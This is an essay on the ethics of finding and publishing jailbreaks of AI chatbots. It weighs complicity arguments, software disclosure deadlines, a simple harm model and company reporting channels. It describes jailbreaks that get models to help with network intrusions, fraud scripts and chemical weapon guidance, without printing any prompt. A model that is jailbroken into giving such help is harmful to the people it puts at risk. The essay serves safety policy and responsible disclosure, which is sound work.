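People who find a jailbreak often say that it would have come out anyway. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in a 1975 essay, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if nobody did the work, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he refuses. Glover points out that a hired killer could use the same excuse.

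Glover was sympathetic to judging acts by their consequences, so he answered the excuse by looking for consequences the scientist had left out. If the scientist refused, he could do something useful instead, might influence colleagues who respect him, and could campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. Small effects can also feed on themselves, which Glover calls a spiral. All of this applies to a well-known finder. If she holds a jailbreak back and explains why, others may follow, but each rushed release makes the next finder more worried about losing the credit. Glover concedes that these considerations won't always be enough. A scientist with no influence, a family to feed and no other job might have little reason to refuse, and the same could be true of an anonymous finder with no followers.

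Some people would refuse anyway, on what Glover calls the Solzhenitsyn principle: the lie may come into the world, but not through me. Glover suspects that this can be a way of staying personally blameless while others are harmed. He discusses Bernard Williams's example of a traveller who can save nineteen captives by shooting a twentieth. Soldiers will shoot all twenty if the traveller refuses, so his refusal could mean nineteen more deaths. The principle is much easier to defend in the hobbyist's case, because her refusal to publish the prompt would leave potential victims no worse off unless publishing it protects people in a way that a private report can't.

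The excuse also covers two situations that are easy to confuse. If a finder's exact prompt is already on a hundred websites, one more copy changes almost nothing. But often she means that many other jailbreaks are available, so one more hardly matters. Glover describes a hundred bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the hundred bowls. The villagers go hungry again, although no bandit has taken enough from anyone to notice. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. Similarly, each finder who adds to a steady supply of short-lived jailbreaks is responsible for part of the harm the supply causes. Lawson (2013) argues more generally that people are to blame for collective harms in which they knowingly participate.

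In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) discussed the most difficult version of the excuse, in which two people each do enough to cause the whole harm. Two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither made him worse off, given what the other did, yet it would be absurd to say that neither acted wrongly. Parfit argued that they acted wrongly because together they killed him. He defined the group that causes a harm as the smallest one whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently.

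That definition doesn't work well for jailbreaks. Suppose a second finder had posted the same prompt on the same Monday. The two finders could have prevented the attack only if both had stayed silent, but the stranger could have prevented it alone. The stranger is therefore the smallest group that could have prevented the attack, so under this definition neither finder is responsible.

Parfit abandoned the appeal to groups in his 1988 draft. He thought it was enough to ask what each person had reason to believe about the effects of her own act. If there is any chance that the others will hold back, she might help by holding back too, and she ought to do so if she loses nothing by it. If the two gunmen had agreed beforehand to shoot, each had already acted wrongly by encouraging the other.

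Suppose a public jailbreak would lead to $1 million of harm, and the hobbyist is 80% sure that somebody else will soon post one as good as hers. There is still a 20% chance that nobody else will, so her post adds an expected $200,000 of harm. It adds more if the other finder would have posted a month later or told the company first. She would need to be very confident that somebody else was about to post one before that became a good excuse. She could reasonably be that confident about a weakly protected model, but not about a well-protected one.

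If somebody else would have published the jailbreak anyway, her post didn't put any extra pressure on the company to fix it either. So she can't use that excuse to disclaim the attack and still take credit for the repair.

### The right to publish and the people at risk

The hobbyist might say that she had a right to publish, whatever the consequences. The best-known relevant philosophical defence of such a right is T. M. Scanlon's 1972 article *A Theory of Freedom of Expression*. Scanlon thought that adults must be free to weigh reasons for themselves, so the state may not suppress speech merely because it persuades people that some harmful act is worth doing. But as lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain, he distinguished speech that persuades or enlightens people from speech that gives them new means of acting. His example is an inventor who finds a way for anyone to make nerve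 gas in a kitchen. Scanlon thought the law could stop the inventor from handing out the recipe, just as it could stop him from handing out the gas.

Under Scanlon's distinction, an essay arguing that people should break into clinics would be protected, but a prompt that gets a chatbot to help them would not. The distinction isn't always clear. The MIT notes raise the question of whether someone who advises bank robbers is really less responsible than the getaway driver, and the statement "these safeguards fail" informs voters but also shows criminals where to look. Still, few texts are as purely a means of doing something as a working prompt.

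The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* describes Scanlon's theory as a limit on legislation rather than a right that speakers hold. So a defender of free speech can consistently oppose a ban on publishing jailbreaks, perhaps because officials would use it to silence critics, and still think the hobbyist acted badly.

The public's right to know doesn't help her much either, since people can usually learn how badly the safeguards fail without seeing the prompt.

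People like the patient, by contrast, never used the chatbot, read the post or agreed to any risk. Consent can't be a strict requirement, because nobody could drive a car if every pedestrian had to agree first. Pedestrians accept traffic partly because they benefit from roads too. The hobbyist could similarly argue that patients benefit from a culture of open publication because it makes every chatbot safer in the long run. This argument is reasonable, and it would justify some risk if publication made people safer than the alternatives would. But drivers must also reduce the risk they impose, for example by having working brakes. Likewise, if private reporting would bring the patient the same benefit with less danger, she has no reason to accept the extra risk of publication.

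### What the developer owes

The company can make most of the same excuses as the hobbyist, and they are no stronger. The stranger chose to commit the crime, but the company knew before launch that some customers would try. The company didn't want the attack, but complicity doesn't require wanting it. If the company says that a rival would have released an equally powerful model anyway, it is making the same argument as Glover's scientist.

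An AI company can't excuse itself by saying that any one user was very unlikely to cause harm. Parfit gives the example of engineers who ignore every one-in-a-million risk when they design nuclear reactors. With enough reactors, each with many components, there would soon be a catastrophe. Similarly, if only one customer in ten million uses a jailbreak for a serious crime in a given year, a company with 200 million customers should expect twenty such crimes that year.

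A company may sometimes still release a model that someone can jailbreak, because no developer can currently rule that out and a strict ban would deprive people of a great deal of useful help. Lepora and Goodin accept that contributing to a wrong can be the lesser evil, but they insist that it is still an evil. A company that relies on this argument owes people some effort to keep the evil small, by testing the model before launch, holding back abilities that its safeguards can't protect, and being honest with customers about how the safeguards perform.

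The company's duties also continue after launch, because it still controls the model. Nobody could have recalled the hobbyist's prompt once people had copied it, but the company could have acted on any of the seven days before the attack. It needed ten days to build a proper defence, but in the meantime it could have made the chatbot refuse nearly all requests about hacking. That would have annoyed many honest programmers, and the company could reasonably have decided against it for a minor jailbreak, but this one was universal and public.

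The company makes money from the model, which is another reason it should take responsibility for accidents. The developer of an open-weight model can't step in after release, so it needs to be more careful beforehand.

### Whether sharing the blame reduces it

If the attack needed the stranger, the hobbyist's prompt and the company's unrepaired model, each of the three parties is responsible for the whole attack rather than a third of it, though they are not equally to blame. The company's carelessness does not lessen the hobbyist's responsibility. Parfit argued against dividing responsibility among the people involved. Suppose it takes four people to rescue a hundred trapped miners, and exactly four are available. If each counts as saving only twenty-five, any one of them should leave to save fifty people elsewhere, and the hundred miners will die. Each rescuer therefore has to count all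 hundred lives as depending on what he does, and the same reasoning applies to harm.

The formula for complicity doesn't divide blame by the number of people involved, so adding a tenth contributor doesn't lower the blame of the other nine.

| | Contribution | What they knew | Wanted the harm? | Could have stopped it that week? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | Carried out the attack | Everything that mattered | Yes | Yes, by not attacking |
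| Hobbyist | Supplied the prompt | That strangers would get it | No | Probably not, once people had copied it |
| Company | Supplied the model and left it open | From Monday, that this prompt worked | No | Probably, by restricting the model |

The stranger is by far the most to blame. Between the hobbyist and the company, the hobbyist was at fault on Monday morning, because the company didn't know the jailbreak existed. By the end of the week, the company had known for days and left the chatbot helping with intrusions, so it was considerably more at fault than before, though the hobbyist was no less so.

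The company's conduct can still indirectly affect how much she is to blame. If it had protected the model so poorly that the stranger could have found his own jailbreak in an hour, her contribution would have mattered much less. If it had ignored her private warnings for months, she would have had a better reason to publish. In both cases she is less to blame because her own act was less harmful or better justified, not because the company is also to blame.

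A court can, however, divide compensation among those responsible. If the attack cost the clinic $300,000, whatever the company pays reduces what the others owe. The stranger may be impossible to find and the hobbyist may have no savings, so the company might end up paying all of it. That would be a sensible way to compensate the clinic, but it wouldn't make the company the worst offender.

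## Where the disclosure rules of computer security fit and where they fail

The hobbyist would have been far less to blame for the attack on the clinic if she had told the company about her prompt and waited for a fix before publishing. Researchers and software companies worked out rules for this kind of disclosure in computer security over decades of argument. The rules work fairly well for a jailbreak of a chatbot that runs on its developer's own servers, but badly for open-weight models, because nobody can repair the copies people have downloaded. They also give little guidance about dangerous answers that a model has already produced.

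### How the rules arose

CERT/CC has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988, when the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, crippled thousands of computers on the early internet. Finders reported flaws to the centre, which told the software's maker and warned the public once there was a fix. Because nothing forced the maker to hurry, some finders lost patience and posted their flaws in full on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, which started in 1993. System administrators and attackers could then read about a flaw on the day somebody announced it.

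In October 2000, CERT/CC (2000) announced a compromise policy on Bugtraq. The centre would normally publish a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not the maker had a fix. It might publish sooner if attackers were already using the flaw, or later if the repair meant changing a technical standard. Government Technology reported at the time that the centre would still not publish exploits. The 45-day rule remains in CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. The centre explains there that it publishes unfixed flaws because finders who see no responsible route to publication often feel they must go public themselves to force a company to act.

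Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, made 90 days the best-known disclosure deadline. For more than a decade before that, Google's researchers had let companies choose the date. Many fixes took over six months, according to Project Zero (2019), and some never came. By July 2025 the team had set a 90-day deadline for 2,131 flaws and had published only 95 without a fix. The team's own figures show that most companies can meet a deadline, but not how fast the same companies would have been without one.

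The deadlines are getting shorter. Willis (2021) announced that the team would wait another 30 days after a fix so that users had time to install it. Silvanovich dropped the extra month in *Policy and Disclosure* (November 2026). She argued that AI helps attackers find flaws sooner, and that they can now work out almost immediately from a patch what it repairs. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets similar terms for flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's software, but doesn't cover jailbreaks that outsiders report to the company.

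| Organisation | Time between report and publication | If a fix comes first |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | The centre can agree another date |
| Project Zero | 90 days, falling to 60 on 2 February 2027 and 30 on 3 January 2028 | The date stays the same |
| Anthropic | 90 days, falling on 1 January 2027 to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others | Full details generally follow 30 days after the patch |

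### What each side gives and gets

In coordinated disclosure, the finder gives the company time in exchange for a fix, credit and the freedom to publish. In *Expanding Transparency*, Google promises to respond promptly and fix flaws within a sensible time, and asks for reasonable notice before the finder publishes. CERT/CC credits finders unless they ask it not to. Google will also normally publish reports itself if they arrive after 1 December 2026 and earn at least $10,000, once the flaw has been fixed for 30 days. The finder can choose to stay anonymous.

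The bargain depends on a deadline. Without one, a company can accept a private report and put off the repair for as long as the finder keeps quiet. Judging by Project Zero's figures, a finder who sets a deadline rarely has to carry out her threat to publish before the flaw is fixed. If she signs an open-ended NDA, she can no longer make that threat, and she loses her only means of making the company repair the flaw.

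### When waiting does less harm

Whether the company deserves the time depends partly on how many attackers already know about the flaw. A simple model can illustrate this.

Let q be the share of attackers who already have the jailbreak. Suppose the developer takes T days to fix it after a private report and T′ days after a public post. Count the harm as the share of attackers who have the jailbreak, multiplied by the number of days it works. A private report then leads to q × T, since only the attackers who already have the jailbreak can use it. A public post leads to 1 × T′, since everyone can use it until the fix. Publishing at once does less harm only if T′ is smaller than q × T, or in other words if

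q > T′ / T

If a jailbreak takes 60 days to fix after a private report and 3 days after a public post, posting it does less harm when more than 3/60, or 5%, of attackers already have it. If 10% have it, a private report leads to 6 units of harm and a public post leads to 3. If only 2% have it, the private report leads to 1.2 units and the post still leads to 3.

The 5% threshold, which may encourage defenders of free release, assumes that the developer works twenty times faster after a public post than after a private report. The study of software patches by Arora and colleagues found a factor of nearly two and a half, which would put the threshold at about 40%. The company in the clinic case needed ten days after the post. If it would also have needed ten days after a private report, the threshold would be 100%, and posting could never have done less harm than reporting privately.

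Developers can fix privately reported flaws very quickly. The law firm Burges Salmon describes two flaws that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. These were security flaws rather than jailbreaks, and the finder was a government body, so a hobbyist who reports a jailbreak might wait longer. But when a developer responds that quickly, publicizing the flaw would save almost no time.

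The model also shows why a deadline helps a finder who doesn't know how careful a company is. Suppose 2% of attackers have the jailbreak and any company will fix it within 3 days of a public post. A careful company fixes a privately reported jailbreak in 10 days, while a careless one ignores private reports and its AI model stays in use for a year.

| What the finder does | Harm with the careful company | Harm with the careless company |
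|---|---|---|
| Reports privately with no deadline | 0.2 | 7.3 |
| Reports privately and publishes after 30 days if there is no fix | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| Publishes at once | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Compared with publishing at once, setting a deadline does 0.6 more harm if the company is careless and 2.8 less if it is careful. On these figures, she would have to be more than 82% sure that the company was careless before publishing at once had the lower expected harm.

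When no fix is possible, a jailbreak works for as long as people use the model. Publishing it cannot shorten that time and adds attackers, so the finder needs another justification, such as giving people a chance to protect themselves.

The model treats all attackers alike, although the few who find a flaw early may be the most capable. Google (2015) argued that "advanced and stealthy actors" often already know about flaws in important software. The model also leaves out the effect of publicity, which may draw in people who would never otherwise have attacked anyone. It omits attackers who have a different jailbreak that works just as well, but including them wouldn't change the comparison because they would count equally on both sides.

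### Whether attackers are catching up with finders

There are signs that q is rising for software. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes Anthropic as saying that it is seeing more cases in which two people find the same flaw, and that a flaw one AI model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. Google receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. That increase is weaker evidence than it sounds, because more reports will produce more duplicates even if the chance of a duplicate for any particular flaw stays the same.

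Embargoed details can also leak. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes two embargoes that failed within about a month of each other, both involving the research firm Calif. In October, details of a flaw in PHP, a programming language for websites, got out, and the project had to release its fix early. In November, details of a Java flaw called Java4Shell got out too. Calif went public early on 17 November, and the Java developers released fixes that afternoon. The developers had presumably been working on the repair during the embargo, so the private report probably deserves some of the credit for the remarkably small T′ that a defender of free release could point to.

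Project Zero and Anthropic both concluded that companies should get less time, but neither concluded that they should get none. The model supports this position. Suppose AI has raised q from 2% to 8%, and a public post still leads to a fix in 3 days. Publishing at once would now do less harm than a private report that leads to a fix in 90 days, for which the threshold is 3.3%, but more harm than one that leads to a fix in 30 days, for which the threshold is 10%. Faster private repair makes immediate publication harder to justify, even when more attackers know about the jailbreak.

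Shorter deadlines have drawbacks. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), companies warned Project Zero that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers, and that firms might fix the flaws it reported before more severe ones or stop trying altogether. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins expects software maintainers to eventually "burn out and give up". His warning applies best to volunteers who maintain free software. A large AI company with a paid security team and control of its own servers has much less excuse for needing three months.

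### Whether a jailbreak is a definite flaw

A software flaw is usually in a specific part of the code. Java4Shell is in a single decoder and affects only certain versions of Java on certain processors, so an administrator can check whether a server is vulnerable. Once the developers have fixed the decoder, anyone can confirm that the flaw is gone.

Jailbreaks are less consistent than software vulnerabilities. The same prompt might work seven times out of ten this week and three times out of ten after an unannounced update. A reworded version might work when the original doesn't. Even a good repair only lowers the success rate, so the finder and the company can disagree in good faith about whether the jailbreak is fixed.

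Careful reporting solves much of this problem. A finder can record which model she tested, on what date, how many times she tried and how often she succeeded, and she and the developer can agree in advance what success rate would count as a fix. Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI systems, sometimes withholds some of its attack examples from developers, according to its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. It can then use them to test whether the developer has fixed the weakness or merely blocked the prompts in the report.

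Software researchers have a milder version of the same problem. Help Net Security reports that Project Zero often went back and forth with a company several times before they agreed whether a flaw was fixed. The team will still track fixes, but the publication date no longer depends on them. A set publication date would save jailbreak finders the same arguments, but they would sometimes publish while the jailbreak still worked.

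Publishing an unfixed jailbreak is more dangerous than publishing most of the unfixed flaws Project Zero finds. Project Zero defends publishing unfixed flaws by pointing out that each report usually covers only one part of an attack that needs several. Completing the attack takes a lot of skilled work, and anyone who can do that work could usually have built a similar attack without the report. This reasoning was already harder to defend by 2026. Silvanovich now assumes that attackers can turn a patch into an attack at once, and a detailed report should help them at least as much as a patch does. The reasoning fails completely for a working jailbreak prompt, which an attacker only has to copy. When a developer misses the deadline, the software rules give the hobbyist a good reason to reveal that the safeguards fail and that the company did nothing, but a much weaker reason to publish the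 prompt.

### Whether anyone can fix it

Google doubts that disclosure programmes are the right way to handle jailbreaks, saying that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, arguing that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks. They were probably thinking of an experiment in *Rapid Response*, by Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024).

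Peng and colleagues took six known kinds of jailbreak and gave their defences a single successful example of each. A language model then wrote up to a thousand imitations of each example, aimed at a range of harmful requests. The best of the five defences they tried was a classifier, trained on these imitations, that screens users' prompts before they reach the chatbot. In tests on three chatbots, including GPT-4o, new attempts of the same six kinds succeeded 99.6% less often than before. Altered versions of each kind, which the classifier had not been trained on, succeeded 93.6% less often. The classifier refused hardly any more harmless requests than before.

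Of every 1,000 attempts that would have worked before the repair, about 4 would still work if they were of the familiar kind, and about 64 if they were of the altered kind. A patient attacker might find one of the 64, unless the developer noticed the failed attempts and closed the account.

The experiment also used models and jailbreaks from two years ago. Peng and colleagues assumed that the developer could recognise a jailbroken answer after the chatbot had given it, but a clever jailbreak may go unnoticed for months. A private report solves that problem because the finder gives the developer an example.

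More recent cases support this. Anthropic deployed a classifier against Amazon's technique within three weeks of the report, though it caused more false alarms. Burges Salmon also describes tests of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent in which the AI Security Institute found over a dozen weaknesses in the safeguards against biological misuse. The findings led OpenAI to make repairs. The institute had unusually deep access, including to versions of the models without safeguards, so its reports were probably easier to act on than a stranger's would be.

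Google and its critics seem to be talking partly about different repairs. Nobody has yet built a chatbot that can't be jailbroken, and doing so may well take years of work across several disciplines. Blocking one reported class of jailbreaks takes days or weeks, and coordinated disclosure requires only that. The patch for Java4Shell didn't rid Java of flaws, but nobody thought that made it pointless to report the flaw privately.

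### Phones and models that nobody can repair

Some flaws outside AI have no fix either. In June 2026 a group called Paradigm Shift published an exploit for a fault in the A12 and A13 chips, which Apple used in the iPhone XS and iPhone 11. No software update can remove the fault, so the only real remedy is a newer device, reports Sims, in *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years*. A similar flaw, made public in 2019, affects every iPhone from the 4S to the X. (Phone owners also call this kind of exploit a jailbreak, but they mean removing Apple's restrictions from a phone.)

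By the q and T calculation, publishing the iPhone exploit could only add attackers, but there are still reasonable arguments for publishing it. An attacker has to get hold of the phone and connect a small computer to it, so the exploit can't be used remotely. An owner who hears about it can take more care of the phone or replace it, since Apple's later chips don't have the fault. Some owners also want to run their own software on a device they have paid for.

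The developer of an open-weight model may know how to block a jailbreak but can't change the copies people have already downloaded. *Policy Pulse* warns that organisations receiving reports of flaws now need to allow for retrained copies that no developer controls. A private report is still worth making, because the developer can build the defence into its next model and companies that run the current one for their customers can add their own filters. But waiting before publishing doesn't bring a fix for the remaining copies any closer, so a deadline serves no purpose for them.

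The arguments for publishing the iPhone exploit give little support for publishing a jailbreak for an open-weight model. An attacker can use the jailbreak from anywhere, and a clinic can't protect itself by replacing somebody else's copy of the model. Publication would mostly help the least capable attackers, because retraining the model takes some skill and computing power that using a copied prompt doesn't. Those attackers matter a good deal if the model is powerful, which weakens the strongest argument for publishing, that it adds little because attackers can retrain the model anyway.

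### Whether one developer is responsible

The usual disclosure rules work best when one company makes the faulty product. Even software researchers struggle to apply them when several companies do. Project Zero gave companies 216 days rather than the standard 90 to deal with Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of computer processors.

CERT/CC and Project Zero disagree about whom to tell about a flaw before publication. CERT/CC generally informs anyone it trusts who can help fix it, often including companies whose products turn out to be safe. Project Zero tells only those responsible for the fix, because it has seen wider sharing lead to leaks and slower repairs.

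Jailbreaks make this choice more pressing, since a prompt written for one company's chatbot may also work on its rivals'. If the hobbyist tells only the first company and publishes when it has finished its repair, she exposes everybody who could be attacked through a rival's chatbot. If she tells ten companies, any of them might leak the prompt, and the embargo has to last until the slowest is ready unless she sets a limit. The most sensible course is probably to tell every company whose chatbot she has found to be affected on the same day and with the same deadline, so that none can delay the others indefinitely.

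She may have trouble reaching some of them. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that 36% of the 264 AI companies it examined had no channel for reports. Developers could do some of this work for her. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* called for a process by which developers would tell each other about significant risks and ways to reduce them. Transluce may also pass details to other developers, and to companies that host their models, when it thinks a flaw will affect those models too.

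### Whether users can protect themselves

Publishing an unfixed software flaw can help the people at risk as well as attackers. Hackaday, for example, explained to its readers that administrators who couldn't install the new version of Java straight away could turn off the faulty feature with one setting.

The clinic can do nothing comparable about a jailbreak. It may not even use the chatbot, and the prompt wouldn't tell its staff which part of their network a stranger was about to attack. But businesses that have built products on the chatbot could add a filter or temporarily switch to another model, and the finder or the developer could warn them privately.

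In another way, a chatbot on its developer's servers is easier to protect than ordinary software. Project Zero worries about the "patch gap", the time between the release of a fix and when a user installs it. In that time, attackers can take the patch apart to learn what it repairs and attack everyone who hasn't updated. A hosted chatbot has no such gap and no patch for attackers to examine, so they can only try their prompts and see which ones still work.

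So developers of hosted chatbots should be able to meet shorter deadlines than most software makers. Someone who finds a jailbreak also has less reason to stay silent after the developer fixes it, as long as it doesn't work on anyone else's model.

### Whether people agree how serious it is

Project Zero says it rarely disagrees with a software maker about how severe a flaw is. Jailbreaks cause far more disputes, as the argument over Amazon's finding showed. The ways software researchers handle disagreement don't transfer well to jailbreaks.

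When Anthropic reports a flaw in someone else's software, it generally accepts the maintainer's view of the flaw's severity. That is polite and probably sensible for software, but the same practice for jailbreaks would let the company whose safeguards failed judge how serious the failure was.

Project Zero avoids the issue by giving every flaw the same deadline. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* reports its reasoning that severity affects how much damage a flaw does but not how likely attackers are to find it. The q and T model leads to the same conclusion. If every attack does ten times as much damage, a private report and a public post both lead to ten times as much harm, so the threshold stays the same. But this holds only while a fix is on its way. Without one, the finder is deciding whether to publish at all, and the worse the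 likely attacks, the stronger the case against publishing.

Google's Project Zero also has a rule that when a company declines to fix a flaw, it publishes the details with the label "WontFix" and from then on treats the flaw as an ordinary bug. This makes sense when the company has examined the flaw and concluded that it doesn't threaten anyone. Google leaves jailbreaks out of its disclosure programme, so a finder might claim the right to treat jailbreaks of Google's models the same way. The comparison is embarrassing for Google but not quite fair, because a company that excludes jailbreaks in general hasn't concluded that a particular one is harmless, and the prompt may be just as useful to an attacker.

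### The case against borrowing the rules

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) warned AI researchers against adopting the habits of computer security. The paper followed an argument about GPT-2, an early language model. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest versions for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version to show that holding the model back was futile. One of them also drew on computer security, objecting that OpenAI's delay was several months, whereas software researchers often wait only about one.

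Shevlane and Dafoe thought that both sides should first ask whether a piece of knowledge helps attackers or defenders more. Its value to attackers depends on whether they would have got it anyway and whether they can use it. The attackers who gain most are in what the two call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Its value to defenders depends largely on whether a good fix exists and how easily it spreads. Knowledge of software flaws is valuable to defenders because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and send it out over the internet.

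Disclosure works much less well when a flaw is hard to fix. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system, and locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible. Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI misuse would often resemble the lock case, because it exploits how people live rather than a mistake in code. For example, criminals used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and a software patch cannot change that. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

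Their argument needs some adjustment for jailbreaks, since they were discussing research and whole models rather than ways round a chatbot's safeguards. One company can repair a jailbreak for a hosted chatbot. This makes it more like a software flaw than a master key by their test, and favours disclosure once the repair is done. But the chatbot's answers can be like the master key. A convincing script for defrauding pensioners works just as well after the developer has blocked the prompt that produced it, and so do instructions for making a pathogen. The hobbyist can use the rules of computer security to decide when to publish the prompt, but a fix doesn't make such answers safe to publish.

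Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make, which is a stricter test than working out the expected harm of one post. It is a good way to choose a rule for everyone, because if all finders discount the harm by assuming that someone else is about to publish, they will all publish. It is less convincing as advice to someone who knows for certain that the same prompt will appear tomorrow.

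Two British government bodies, the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute, were more hopeful about adapting the rules. They worked together on the Institute's post *From bugs to bypasses*, about how far the methods of computer security can help with AI safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine reports that they thought bug bounties could reduce the risk from people who get round safeguards, much as disclosure programmes have made software more secure.

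### Transluce's two categories

Transluce's August 2026 policy is one of the more careful attempts to decide which AI flaws the software disclosure rules should cover. It divides these flaws into security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws.

A security vulnerability must be reproducible, clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable. It must also give malicious people meaningful help in causing harm in the near future, and have a specific technical fix that the developer could feasibly make. Universal jailbreaks generally qualify, as do some weaknesses that unlock help with hacking or biological weapons. Transluce will generally tell the developer about a vulnerability first and publish within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait longer and the developer is making a real effort.

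Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before disclosing behavioural flaws such as flattery, deception, hate speech and bad responses to users in distress. It considers whether a fix is likely during the waiting period and whether secrecy would help the public. If a chatbot flatters people into bad decisions, they can switch to another as soon as they know, and criminals gain very little from the news.

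The division is sensible, because an embargo is useful only when secrecy protects someone while the developer works on a repair. But the division depends heavily on whether jailbreaks can be fixed, which is disputed. If Google is right that fixing them takes years, a universal jailbreak would fail the requirement for a feasible fix. It would then count as a behavioural flaw, and Transluce would have no general commitment to warn the developer, even though the jailbreak would be just as dangerous.

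Transluce partly covers this gap with an exception for information hazards, meaning true information whose spread would do more harm than good. Transluce may withhold details that would mainly help malicious people, especially when the model is open-weight or nobody can patch the flaw. An unfixable jailbreak would therefore lose the protection of the 60-day rule but could still stay private. The exception relies on Transluce's judgement, and it is easier to trust an organisation with a published policy to make that judgement than a finder who wants to be first.

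Transluce also allows itself to skip the private warning if a developer offers no safe harbour or has a record of retaliating against researchers. Such a developer might well fix the flaw if warned, and the people harmed by an early release would have had no say in how the developer treats researchers.

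## Whether missing or secretive reporting channels justify publication

Coordinated disclosure starts with a private report, so it needs a developer that will accept one. Several leading AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, and the programmes that pay for jailbreaks require finders to keep quiet indefinitely. Many finders post on X instead. If a developer ignores reports, finders have a good reason to tell the public that its safeguards fail, but seldom a good reason to publish a working prompt.

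### Where a finder can report a jailbreak

When Barton-Cooper and Gleave reviewed the options for reporting jailbreaks in August 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete one. Both run bug bounties for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Finders have to apply and sign an NDA before they can submit, and the company then grades their work by criteria they can't see.

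OpenAI also has a public programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, which pays for problems such as hidden text that hijacks an AI agent but excludes jailbreaks. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* quotes the company as saying that it periodically runs private campaigns on particular harms and invites researchers to apply when they arise. Someone who finds a jailbreak between campaigns, or whose application fails, can't use either programme.

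The table shows what each company offered in August 2026.

| Channel | Jailbreaks covered | Who can use it | Payment | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's private bounties | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Accepted applicants | Yes | Only with OpenAI's consent |
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | None | Anyone | For other flaws | Does not arise |
| Anthropic's weapons bounty | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Accepted applicants | Yes | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
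| Anthropic's cyber programme | Hacking, for Fable 5 only | Anyone | No | Yes, after agreeing the timing |
| Google | None, but users can flag an answer inside the product | Any user | No | No agreed terms |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | None, but there is an email address for model problems | Anyone | No | No agreed terms |
| Meta | None | Nobody | No | No agreed terms |

A finder has to choose between getting paid and keeping the right to speak. Anthropic has written that a lack of legitimate, well-paid channels is a risk, because a malicious finder may sell the jailbreak on a black market.

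Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's product feedback. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement. Google also has a form for legal complaints, but doesn't guarantee that it will act on a submission. These may be adequate for reporting one bad answer, but they are useless for reporting a universal jailbreak because neither has anywhere to explain the method.

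The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, looked at disclosure and bug bounties for its Summer 2026 Safety Index. For risk assessment, it gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. This category is evidently too broad to be a useful measure of jailbreak reporting, since Google got the same grade as OpenAI and Anthropic, which accept jailbreak reports.

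A finder can also go to an outside body. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. CERT/CC and Mozilla's bug bounty for generative AI both take reports about any company's system, share them with other organisations and allow public disclosure. Neither can make a developer respond, but a finder who says she had nowhere to go may not have heard of them. Many of the researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels, and even fewer knew about coordinators such as CERT/CC. The companies are partly to blame, since they often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report.

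### An email to xAI

xAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models and told finders to email the safety team instead. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper did so. He reported a universal jailbreak and attached screenshots of the model's answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated reply.

This is Barton-Cooper's account alone, and a company can fix a reported problem without writing back. A finder in his position should test the jailbreak again before concluding that nobody acted. But anything xAI may have learned from his report wasn't enough to keep Grok 4.5, a later xAI model, from doing worst of the four models that Timm and colleagues tested in 2026.

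Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits discourages developers from acknowledging reports. Legal scholars have warned since 2024 that a written record of a model's risks could later help someone prove negligence. That fear may influence some companies, but having too few staff to answer reports would explain xAI's silence equally well. Ignoring a report is also a doubtful way to avoid liability, because the finder still has her email and the automated reply showing it arrived.

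Barton-Cooper and Gleave described the episode publicly in August 2026, ten months after the email, and left out the method.

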